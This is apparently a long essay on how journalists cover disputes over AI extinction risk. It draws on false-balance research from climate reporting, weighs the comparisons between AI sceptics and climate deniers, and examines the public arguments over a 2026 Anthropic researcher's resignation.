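Journalists kept quoting climate contrarians, but often to reject what they said. In *Beyond false Balance*, Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) analysed 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in 25 news outlets across five countries. Each of four basic claims, such as that people are causing most of the warming, was challenged in only 2 to 4% of the articles. Yet almost one in five articles mentioned or quoted a contrarian, and over 69% of those portrayed the contrarian negatively, for example by pointing out a lack of expertise in climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser call this dismissive quotation. Only 11 articles presented contrarians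 favourably, and most of those did not quote them. Very few writers produced much of the remaining doubt. In Britain, a single *Daily Telegraph* columnist wrote 48% of the 77 articles that challenged the basic claims.

Petersen and colleagues, whose comparison of publication records came up earlier, also counted the media articles that featured each group.

| People compared | Where the articles appeared | Articles featuring contrarians | Articles featuring scientists |
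|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All sources, including blogs | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group, all with scientific publications | All sources, including blogs | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group, all with scientific publications | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The first row partly reflects how Petersen and colleagues chose people. They took the contrarians from lists that included conference speakers and people profiled by a website that tracks climate disinformation, so many were already public figures. They chose the scientists by how often other researchers cited them. The near tie in mainstream outlets is harder to justify, because the contrarians represent a very small part of expert opinion. But the totals don't distinguish articles that relied on a contrarian from articles that debunked one.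 Counting how often journalists quote Yudkowsky or LeCun would have the same weakness.

### What opposing quotations do to readers

False balance misleads people. Cook and colleagues found that giving contrarians as much space as climate scientists lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree, especially among supporters of free markets. In the three experiments in *When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022), reading contrarian views on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read the mainstream view. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert.

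The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the journalist presents the disagreement and also says how much evidence or expert support each side has. In Imundo and Rapp's study of this approach, people who read a statement about the scientific consensus after the contrarian arguments did not lower their estimates of how much scientists agree, and in some cases raised them. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also reports that such statements reduced some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

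In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) put the remedy to a harder test. He showed 393 Americans the exact percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with a statement. About half the participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who didn't, and they knew how he had chosen the comments. The panel largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

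When the economists largely agreed, the two comments made people think there was much less agreement, even though the true figures were on the same screen. People were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

These results are compatible with Imundo and Rapp's. Telling readers about a consensus helps, but a quotation from each side can still undo some of the benefit. Koehler suggests that people may not sufficiently discount a comment they know was picked for being unusual, or that two opposing comments may make them picture two equal camps. He did not test which explanation is right.

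His experiments with film reviews are more useful for thinking about AI, where opinions vary by degree. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated its average score. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. For mediocre films, which divided the critics, the excerpts barely changed the estimates. But when Koehler asked one set of participants how much the critics agreed overall, those who had read the extreme reviews saw much less agreement than those who had seen only the counts. Others, who had read two typical reviews, saw more agreement.

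Quoting Yudkowsky and LeCun in an article is like showing readers the best and worst reviews of a film. If the results carry over, readers who also see survey figures may get the average opinion about right but still think the field is split into two hostile camps. Quoting two researchers who both put the risk near 5% would make the field look more united than it is.

### When experts really disagree

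The political scientist Eric Merkley, quoted in The Journalist's Resource, urges journalists to point out broad expert agreement whenever it exists. This is sound advice, but reporters first need to know whether experts agree. To find out, Time recommends Goldman's and Anderson's criteria and a simpler check from the sociologist Harry Collins. When Thabo Mbeki decided in 1999 that pregnant women with HIV should not get the drug AZT, he cited a large scientific literature on its dangers. Such papers existed, but Collins says anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were out of date and very few were still appearing. A similar search on AI extinction would find recent work by leading researchers who disagree, so experts really are divided.

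Reporters also have an advantage over Goldman's novice, because they can call several leading experts and ask each about the others' claims. Zvi Reich, who studies journalism, suggests reporters keep a regular panel of trusted advisers from different fields. A reporter with a security specialist on her panel could have asked whether OpenAI's mistakes before the Hugging Face break-in were unusual. The Science Media Centre's *Balance in science reporting* recommends consulting scientists who know the field but took no part in the research.

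Even in a real dispute, whether equal time is fair depends on the question. Most respondents to Field's survey thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so equal time on that question would overstate the sceptics' support. They were much more evenly divided on whether those risks are overstated, so equal time would be roughly fair there. Equal time on whether extinction is almost certain would greatly overstate support for Yudkowsky, whose estimate is far above most researchers'. A reporter therefore needs to decide which question her article is about before looking for an opposing voice.

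The philosopher Vanessa Schipani, a former journalist who fact-checked politicians' scientific claims, thinks reporters should rely less on consensus. In *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, Schipani argues that the public sees scientists as sources of indisputable facts who deserve trust only when they agree. But governments often have to act before the evidence is complete, and scientists then disagree partly because they fear different mistakes. Someone who worries most about poisoning people will want to ban a pesticide on weaker evidence than someone who worries most about losing a useful product. If people trust only a consensus, they will distrust most of the science that governments use.

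Schipani wants reporters to find out how scientists justify their claims and to report the answers. She wants them to ask why an expert prefers one explanation over others, what evidence would change the expert's mind, whether anyone is looking for that evidence, and which harms the expert most wants to avoid. Schipani considers a scientist who can't answer at least partly untrustworthy until they do. Readers can trust an expert without sharing the expert's values. For example, someone can believe what health officials say about the risk of a medium-rare burger and still eat one.

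For AI, a reporter could ask Hinton why he says 10% and not 1%, and ask LeCun what a system would have to do before he started to worry. She could ask both whether they would rather risk delaying useful medicines or risk losing control of AI. Readers would learn much more from the answers than from the usual pair of quotations. But a reporter on a Sunday shift has little time to ask, and may not know enough to tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. Schipani thinks specialist science journalists can learn to do this, which is plausible, but reporters on other beats write many of the stories about AI.

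She also expects people who get used to scientific disagreement to stop treating it as a reason for distrust. Time points out that this is still an empirical question. He cites a German study in which scientists gained credibility, especially with politically sceptical people, when they explained their policy views and acknowledged that other views were reasonable. But that experiment tested how scientists talk, and Gustafson and Rice found that reports of disagreement among experts often reduce trust.

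Telling the history of a dispute may also help readers see why experts disagree. The Open Notebook's *How to Write About Scientific Debates* (2026) describes an article that took this approach to the universe's expansion rate, for which physicists using different methods get two competing values. An article on AI could do the same by explaining why Hinton changed his mind and LeCun didn't.

### One story in three versions

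In this invented example, a computer scientist called Ana Reyes has given a speech about extinction. A reporter in a hurry might quote only her:

> Advanced AI could wipe out humanity within decades, the computer scientist Ana Reyes warned on Tuesday. "We are building something we won't be able to control," she said.

A reader would probably infer that experts in general are alarmed, since nobody in the article disagrees. If the reporter had rung a sceptic and quoted only him, the same reader might have concluded that experts see nothing to worry about. A balanced version quotes both:

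> The computer scientist Ana Reyes warned on Tuesday that advanced AI could wipe out humanity within decades. Tom Hale, who also studies AI, called the idea baseless. "Nobody knows how to build such a machine," he said.

This version is more accurate, because readers learn that qualified people disagree. But they would probably infer that half the field agrees with Reyes and half with Hale, and they have no way of knowing that many researchers think extinction unlikely but possible. A weight-of-evidence version says more about the rest of the field:

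> AI researchers disagree about whether the technology could wipe out humanity. Ana Reyes warned on Tuesday that it could happen within decades, while Tom Hale calls the idea baseless. Half of the researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or more, although only about 15% of those invited replied. Nobody has a tested way of measuring the risk.

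A reader would infer that Reyes is not a crank, that many researchers take the danger seriously, and that their numbers are guesses. This is the best of the three, but it reports the weight of expert opinion rather than the weight of evidence. It also depends on which survey the reporter chose. If she had cited the one in which most researchers named something else as their main worry, readers would have thought Reyes much more isolated. Both surveys are relevant, so if she has room for only one, she should at least tell readers what the researchers were asked.

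## The climate comparison and its opposing uses

Both sides of the AI dispute complain of false balance, because each sees itself as the counterpart of climate scientists. People who dismiss the danger can liken those who warn of it to climate contrarians, a loud minority at the edge of a field, while those who warn of it liken their opponents to climate deniers. President Trump calls warnings about both climate change and AI hoaxes. Some critics of the industry think AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's old strategy of downplaying the dangers of its products.

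### A loud minority

Critics have made most parts of the argument that people who warn about AI resemble climate contrarians, but explicit comparisons are hard to find. The closest recent case is Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a Techdirt review of the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*. She accuses the film of false balance, giving the example that it puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. False balance is the usual complaint about climate coverage, but she doesn't mention climate contrarians. The nearest thing to a climate comparison in her review comes from the other side, from Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in the film and hopes it will do for AI what Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* did for global warming.

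Weiss-Blatt's example works because she chose Yudkowsky. She could not have made the same complaint about a film that put Li next to Hinton or Bengio.

In May 2023, Sara Hooker, then head of the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a leading machine-learning conference that month. She said public discussion nevertheless treated it as the dominant view. The few researchers at the conference who talked about it said they felt marginalised. LeCun has also called the experts who warn of extinction a very small minority.

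If Hooker is right, the situation looks a little like the one described in *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* (2019), a news report on Petersen and colleagues' finding that contrarians got more coverage overall than climate scientists. But most papers at a machine-learning conference are about making systems work better, so a subject can be rare there even if most attendees don't reject it. Extinction was also missing from the ten most common main worries in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's survey, but that survey asked researchers only what worried them most.

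### "AI risk denial"

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, took the comparison between AI sceptics and climate deniers further. He asked whether doubt about superintelligence might become a political tool, as doubt about smoking and global warming had. Other industries had already copied the tobacco industry's strategy to fend off rules on acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, meant to improve understanding of a subject, from politicised scepticism, meant to serve some other purpose such as avoiding regulation, though one person can have both aims.

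Baum found little of this in AI. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack their opponents. Etzioni had published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologised. Baum did notice that some academics had a possible motive to play down talk of superintelligence, because they remembered how funding collapsed after earlier promises about AI failed. Technology executives had a possible motive to play down any risk from computers. But he took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

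He also thought the tobacco strategy would work unusually well for AI, because the people who know most about the technology also build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco were also the experts on whether it causes cancer. Many researchers already doubted the danger without anyone paying them to, and some of the companies own the search engines and social networks where people would hear about it. His fears have only partly come true so far. The industry now spends heavily on politics, but its main political group campaigns about AI rules rather than about whether extinction is possible.

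Yampolskiy goes much further than Baum. He says he first wrote of an "AI risk denier" in 2015. His definition, which borrows its wording from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, covers people who reject what scientists agree on about the danger or doubt it without good reason. He argues that climate denial dangerously delayed government action and that denial about AI could do the same, with less time to recover. If AI suddenly improved itself to superintelligence, he writes, it would be like the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week. He also compares people in the AI industry to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and the oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate despite knowing better.

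In the paper, Yampolskiy is more generous to sceptics than this suggests. He calls them very smart and ethical, and reserves the charge of pure denialism for people who deny the risks of existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. By that standard LeCun is a sceptic, not a denier, because he accepts that AI systems have run out of control but disputes what this implies.

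Under Yampolskiy's definition, deniers contradict a consensus, but he doesn't show that one exists. He says there is broad agreement, among AI safety researchers and beyond, that people should devote resources to making AI safe, but many sceptics would accept that too. He cites open letters with thousands of signatures, but one of the letters is about autonomous weapons. He also quotes a 2009 panel of the main American AI society, whose members were sceptical overall that AI would rapidly improve itself or that people would lose control of it on a large scale. The panel met long before today's systems existed, but its report still doesn't support his charge that sceptics are defying the experts.

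Yampolskiy later considers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried. He classes it as biased and replies that a majority can be wrong. An early reader of the paper pointed out that his position is inconsistent. If sceptics are wrong because they contradict the experts, then it must matter what most experts think.

His best argument, which doesn't depend on a consensus, is that denying all risk from AI is unsound because someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. This is surely right, but LeCun and Huang can accept that criminals will misuse AI and still doubt that it could kill everyone.

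Field makes the climate comparison briefly, writing that scepticism about climate science delayed policy and that "AI safety skepticism could be catastrophic". He also warns that undue alarmism could do harm. His survey is evidence against a consensus. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

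### The "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, President Trump answered them in six posts on his social network. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the idea that AI will destroy the world "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also suggested the people asking for AI guardrails were the same ones who had warned about climate change.

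Trump had been calling global warming a hoax for more than a decade. In 2012 he tweeted that the Chinese had created the concept to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. He now wrote that China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

His allies had already been saying that the alarm was manufactured. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Tobacco companies made much the same complaint about an "anti-smoking industry". The resemblance doesn't make Sacks wrong about AI, but alleging a conspiracy doesn't answer the arguments about AI risk, just as it didn't answer those about smoking.

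Trump was right to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But "hoax" is a poor answer, because it would mean executives had invented a danger to ruin themselves. They might instead sincerely believe in the danger, or expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* argues the case at greater length, calling warnings about AI "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line". On this account, activists predict a catastrophe, demand that the government take control, and, when the catastrophe doesn't happen, set a new date. The article notes that some of the same people are involved. Bill McKibben, who wrote an early book on global warming, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* now cites both climate change and AI when it sets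 its Doomsday Clock.

The argument depends on climate warnings having been false, but the main ones were not. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. All 17 predicted warming, and ten were consistent with the observed rate. If AI warnings resembled climate warnings, that would be a reason to take them more seriously. McKibben's signature is only weak evidence either way, because being right about the climate doesn't make him an expert on AI.

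The Dossier also changes the subject when it tests the AI warnings. It says their central claim can be tested now, then cites data showing that AI has not caused mass unemployment. These data may count against Senator Sanders's predictions about jobs, but they have no bearing on extinction.

Someone who accepts climate science can still object that AI warnings are more like religious prophecy. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has traced how popular books about intelligent machines repeat themes from Jewish and Christian writings on the end of the world, such as the promise of new and perfect bodies. But a prediction can resemble a myth and still be true. AI researchers' past predictions are a better reason for doubt. Japan's government put $850 million into a much-publicised AI project that had achieved little by the time it ended in 1992. That record was a good reason to expect slow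 progress, but it is a weaker one now because forecasters have more recently tended to underestimate what AI would do.

### The tobacco strategy in reverse

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes a different comparison, with the tobacco industry. He was writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. He says Meta and YouTube now use the same tactic. When they were accused in court in 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak.

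Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do the opposite, drawing attention to disasters their products might cause one day so that the harms those products already cause, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He also notes that Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but did not observe it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction in a speech and praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed. Some months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of Europe's AI law.

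These events are consistent with a strategy like one Baum had foreseen. He thought companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. But the moratorium letter is weak evidence of this, because the Future of Life Institute organised it and Bengio and Russell signed it, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for many reasons, including lobbying that never mentioned extinction. And if no industry has ever tried to profit by calling its own product a threat to civilisation, some of the executives may have believed the warning.

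The strategy would also work only if fear of extinction made people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in experiments published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Politicians have less time than survey participants and may still neglect one problem for another. Kayser-Bril's argument is therefore more plausible when applied to legislators' attention than to public opinion.

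### Denying that AI works

Some writers use "AI denialism" differently, to mean the belief that AI is not very capable or important. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, uses it this way in *The rise of AI denialism* (2025). He thinks people are in the first stage of grief over losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth, and so they tell themselves that AI progress is stalling.

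Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, describes three forms of this belief: that AI is incompetent, that it only matches patterns without understanding anything, and that it will have little effect on the economy. Mounk replies to the second that a system that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world regardless of how it works.

The term "denial" fits the first of these beliefs better than doubt about extinction, because anyone can check what AI systems can do, and they can already do a great deal. The other two beliefs depend partly on interpretation and forecasting, and informed people still disagree about them.

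Someone can also be unworried about extinction without being a denialist in Mounk's sense. Huang, for example, thinks AI is enormously capable and that the fears are overblown. Someone else might think today's chatbots are useless but fear what a later invention could do. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about "AI denialists" whether the writer is defending the industry's products or warning against them.

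Mind Matters (2026) complained in a reply to Rosenberg that writers who use the word can simply "point, declare victory, and move on". Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which rejects mainstream evolutionary biology, so it has its own reasons to dislike talk of denialism. The complaint is still fair, because a theory about why people hold a belief is not evidence that the belief is false.

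### Testing the two main comparisons

Each side's favourite comparison is an argument with several premises. The table sets out what each argument would need in order to work.

| Question | If people who warn are like climate contrarians | If people who dismiss the danger are like climate deniers | What the AI dispute is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do experts think? | Nearly all reject the danger | Nearly all accept it | They are divided |
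| How good is the evidence? | It strongly suggests that AI is safe | It strongly suggests that extinction is a serious possibility | It is fairly good on present systems and thin on much stronger ones |
| Who has the money? | Those who profit from the warnings | Those who profit from doubt | Both sides have rich backers |
| Who opposes costly action? | People who warn | People who dismiss the danger | Mostly people who dismiss the danger |
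| What would refute each view? | Results that people who warn ignore | Results that people who dismiss the danger ignore | Few results could refute either view soon |

The first premise fails for both arguments, but the consensus among climate scientists is that people are warming the planet, not that warming will kill everyone. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century as about 0.1% from climate change and 10% from AI.

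The AI counterpart of "people are warming the planet" is therefore a much more modest claim than that AI will cause extinction, perhaps that AI systems sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. Hinton and LeCun both accept this. It would be fair to compare someone who denied it to a climate denier, but not someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction.

The two fields also rest on very different kinds of evidence. Baum points out that the basic physics of greenhouse gases is simple enough to demonstrate in a laboratory, while forecasts about superintelligence depend on ideas about intelligence that are much harder to pin down. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. After four more decades of research, the IPCC narrowed this to a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees.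 Estimates of the risk from AI still range from almost zero to almost certain.

The amount of data differs even more. In an online argument about whether "deniers" was a fair name for AI sceptics, one participant guessed that climate science had trillions of data points and the case for AI catastrophe about a hundred. The gap is certainly huge, though those numbers aren't measurements. Another participant replied that the claim was only that AI poses an existential risk, and that the sceptics were the ones confidently dismissing something. This is a good reply to anyone who puts the risk near zero, because showing that a danger deserves attention takes much less evidence than showing that it will happen. But it does not help Yudkowsky, who needs strong evidence for a probability above 95%.

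The thin evidence for AI extinction risk doesn't make people who warn about it comparable to climate contrarians either. Contrarians have to explain away a large body of measurements, while people who warn about AI contradict no comparable evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

The accusation each side makes most readily is that money influences the other's views. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt complains that journalists rarely mention the billionaires who fund organisations devoted to existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science who is baffled by the warnings, was fairer than either. He told VentureBeat that existential-risk organisations raise money by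 convincing donors that the risk is real, and that researchers like him raise it by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will be useful.

ExxonMobil's publicity cast doubt on global warming while the company's own scientists confirmed the science. The oil industry is a poor match for AI in this respect, because some AI company leaders state the danger publicly while they keep building. Readers can fairly doubt their motives, but these companies are not hiding the danger as Exxon did.

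Climate contrarians want governments to leave a profitable industry alone. On AI, sceptics usually take that position, and the people who warn of extinction usually want expensive restrictions. This is the weakest point in the comparison between those who warn about AI and climate contrarians. For a critic who wants an example of a minority raising false alarms, anti-vaccine campaigners are a closer match, because they also want people to give up something useful over a danger that most experts reject. That comparison is imperfect too, because large trials and decades of use show that vaccines are safe, while nobody has tested superintelligence.

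Claims about global warming are also much easier to test. If the sun were causing it, for example, the upper atmosphere should be warming too, but satellites and weather balloons show it cooling, as greenhouse theory predicts. The Dossier says that AI warnings are unfalsifiable because, when a catastrophe doesn't happen, alarmists can say that they prevented it or that it is still to come. This is a fair worry about extinction, but sceptics can protect their view just as easily by blaming every incident on bad engineering. Both sides could reduce the problem by saying in advance which behaviour, in which kind of system, would count against their view.

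The comparison with climate deniers is useful mostly for Baum's original warning that companies which could lose money from regulation have a reason to exaggerate doubt, and can do so with the help of honest sceptics. Climate history also shows that waiting for complete certainty can be a serious mistake. Neither point shows that sceptics of AI risk are wrong. The comparison with contrarians gives readers a reason to check whether a much-quoted speaker represents many researchers or few, and this applies to LeCun as much as to Yudkowsky.

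### Does calling people deniers work?

Yampolskiy thinks it is important to call out AI risk denialism explicitly. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes the minds of the people called deniers, or of anyone listening. In the vaccine experiments described earlier, a science denier swayed audiences less after an expert named the denier's misleading technique. But calling someone a denier, unlike naming a technique, doesn't explain what is wrong with their argument. Many people will also hear "denier" as an insult, and insults lowered trust in the speaker in König and Jucks's study.

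Telling people about the scientific consensus works on climate change, but campaigners can't do the same for AI without misreporting what experts think. Baum suggested that researchers try to build a real consensus first and then publicise it, though he expected this to be difficult.

The comparison could also do harm by tying AI to a dispute that already divides Americans. Field worries that names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" are making the argument tribal. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vice President Vance and the Republican Speaker of the House backed Trump's posts, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Kahan and colleagues found that people judge climate experts largely by whether those experts share their side's view. If opinion on AI divides the same way, Americans may accept or dismiss Hinton for reasons unrelated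 to AI.

People who warn about AI probably have more to lose from the climate comparison than their opponents do, because some of their supporters side with the skeptics on climate. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, had earlier pressed Trump to leave the Paris climate agreement. Conservatives like him may listen to a warning about AI, but they are unlikely to welcome one that begins by comparing doubters to climate deniers.

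## The Coxon resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X, six days before President Trump called fears about AI a hoax. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". Strangers soon argued about his experience, his colleagues, his shares and the people who had promoted his posts.

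### What Coxon did and wrote

Coxon is 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked for a while as a biostatistician before joining OpenAI.

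Coxon resigned on Tuesday, 8 September 2026, posting that evening, Pacific time. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives the correct day, but *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) gives Monday.

His central claim was that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never told people what to do about it. That isn't quite fair, because his sixth post suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, though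 he didn't say how the ban would work.

Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He said four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), repeats a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most, and some critics say six weeks. The four-month figure fits his statement that he left two months before his shares vested, since Anthropic's staff must stay six months to keep any. Whichever figure is right, he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so he had much less time to observe Anthropic.

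The first post had over 115 million views within a day and 173 million by 25 September. One person can account for several views, but earlier warnings still drew far fewer. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

paddo thinks Coxon's posts spread because his colleagues confirmed them. Lichtenberg points to timing, since the public had turned against data centres earlier that year. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so, as Lichtenberg says, the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

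### Was he a junior employee?

One critic dismissed Coxon as an entry-level employee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, calls this absurd in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), because Coxon had already spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus rejects Coxon's warning about extinction, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Coxon's experience. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, accuses Coxon of joining in media manipulation, but he also says that Coxon knows what he is doing and that Goertzel would probably hire him if Coxon weren't a "doomer".

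Praise from two opponents is better evidence of Coxon's competence than praise from his allies would be. But seniority matters little to his central claim, because even a junior employee can hear what colleagues say about extinction, and an expert on pretraining can be wrong about whether extinction will happen.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution.

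These people provide excellent evidence for Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs, because they were describing their own. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan also counted against his employer. But he did not confirm Coxon's date, since Coxon wrote about the end of this decade and Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) blurred this difference by reporting that all three Anthropic researchers had warned about this decade.

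Marks's remark about seniority could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that the earliest employees joined a company known for caution because they were already worried. Since Hubinger, Marks and Benton all do safety research at the same company, their agreement is much weaker evidence about the danger than three independent judgements would be.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, he wrote that pacing AI development doesn't mean halting training. paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy, and that Amodei lost nothing by agreeing. The second point seems too harsh, because telling a television audience that a man who accuses Anthropic of gambling with lives is mostly right could have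 frightened customers and regulators. But agreeing also let Amodei present his own plan as the answer.

Readers who believed Hubinger still drew very different conclusions from his reply. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated it as a scandal in itself, under the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. According to Axios, other critics thought Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour them.

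### Shares given up and a scholarship received

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left before any of his shares vested. If he had cared mainly about money, he could have waited two months. But he still had shares in OpenAI, which would gain value from hype and probably lose it under the ban he suggested. Goertzel adds that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, explaining to the public what the next few years might bring. A famous resignation would help that career. The lost shares are therefore good evidence that he wasn't advertising Anthropic, but weaker evidence that he had nothing to gain.

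Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, saw the posts as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". He had noticed that people who warn of extinction promoted the thread within minutes, and he linked them to the funding networks of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk replied that the groundwork for this "psy op" had taken a long time to prepare. Musk owns a competing AI company and has himself endorsed developing ways to pace the most advanced AI work.

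Goertzel also writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. The college has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the records of individual awards no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

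Most of these facts had an innocent reading and a suspicious one.

| Fact | Innocent reading | Suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon left Anthropic after a few months | He gave up shares that he could soon have kept | He took the job to influence the company and then chose his moment to leave |
| The *Wall Street Journal* quoted him in an article 18 minutes before he posted | People who resign with a message often brief the press | He was part of an organised campaign |
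| People who warn about AI promoted his posts within minutes | They follow the subject and agreed with him | Their funders wanted to spread the story |
| He had links to effective altruism before he worked on AI | He had sincerely held his concerns for years | The movement had sent him |

The facts in the second and third rows do little to distinguish a sincere resignation from a staged one. Someone who believes that everybody may die has good reason to tell a newspaper first and ask friends to spread the word. A paid campaigner would do the same, so the likelihood ratio for either fact is close to one.

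Coxon's earlier links matter more, because they suggest he was worried before he worked at an AI company. If so, his alarm is weaker evidence that working there makes people afraid. This is Goertzel's best point, but it doesn't show that anybody planned the resignation. The 2022 scholarship wasn't payment for the 2026 posts, and Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

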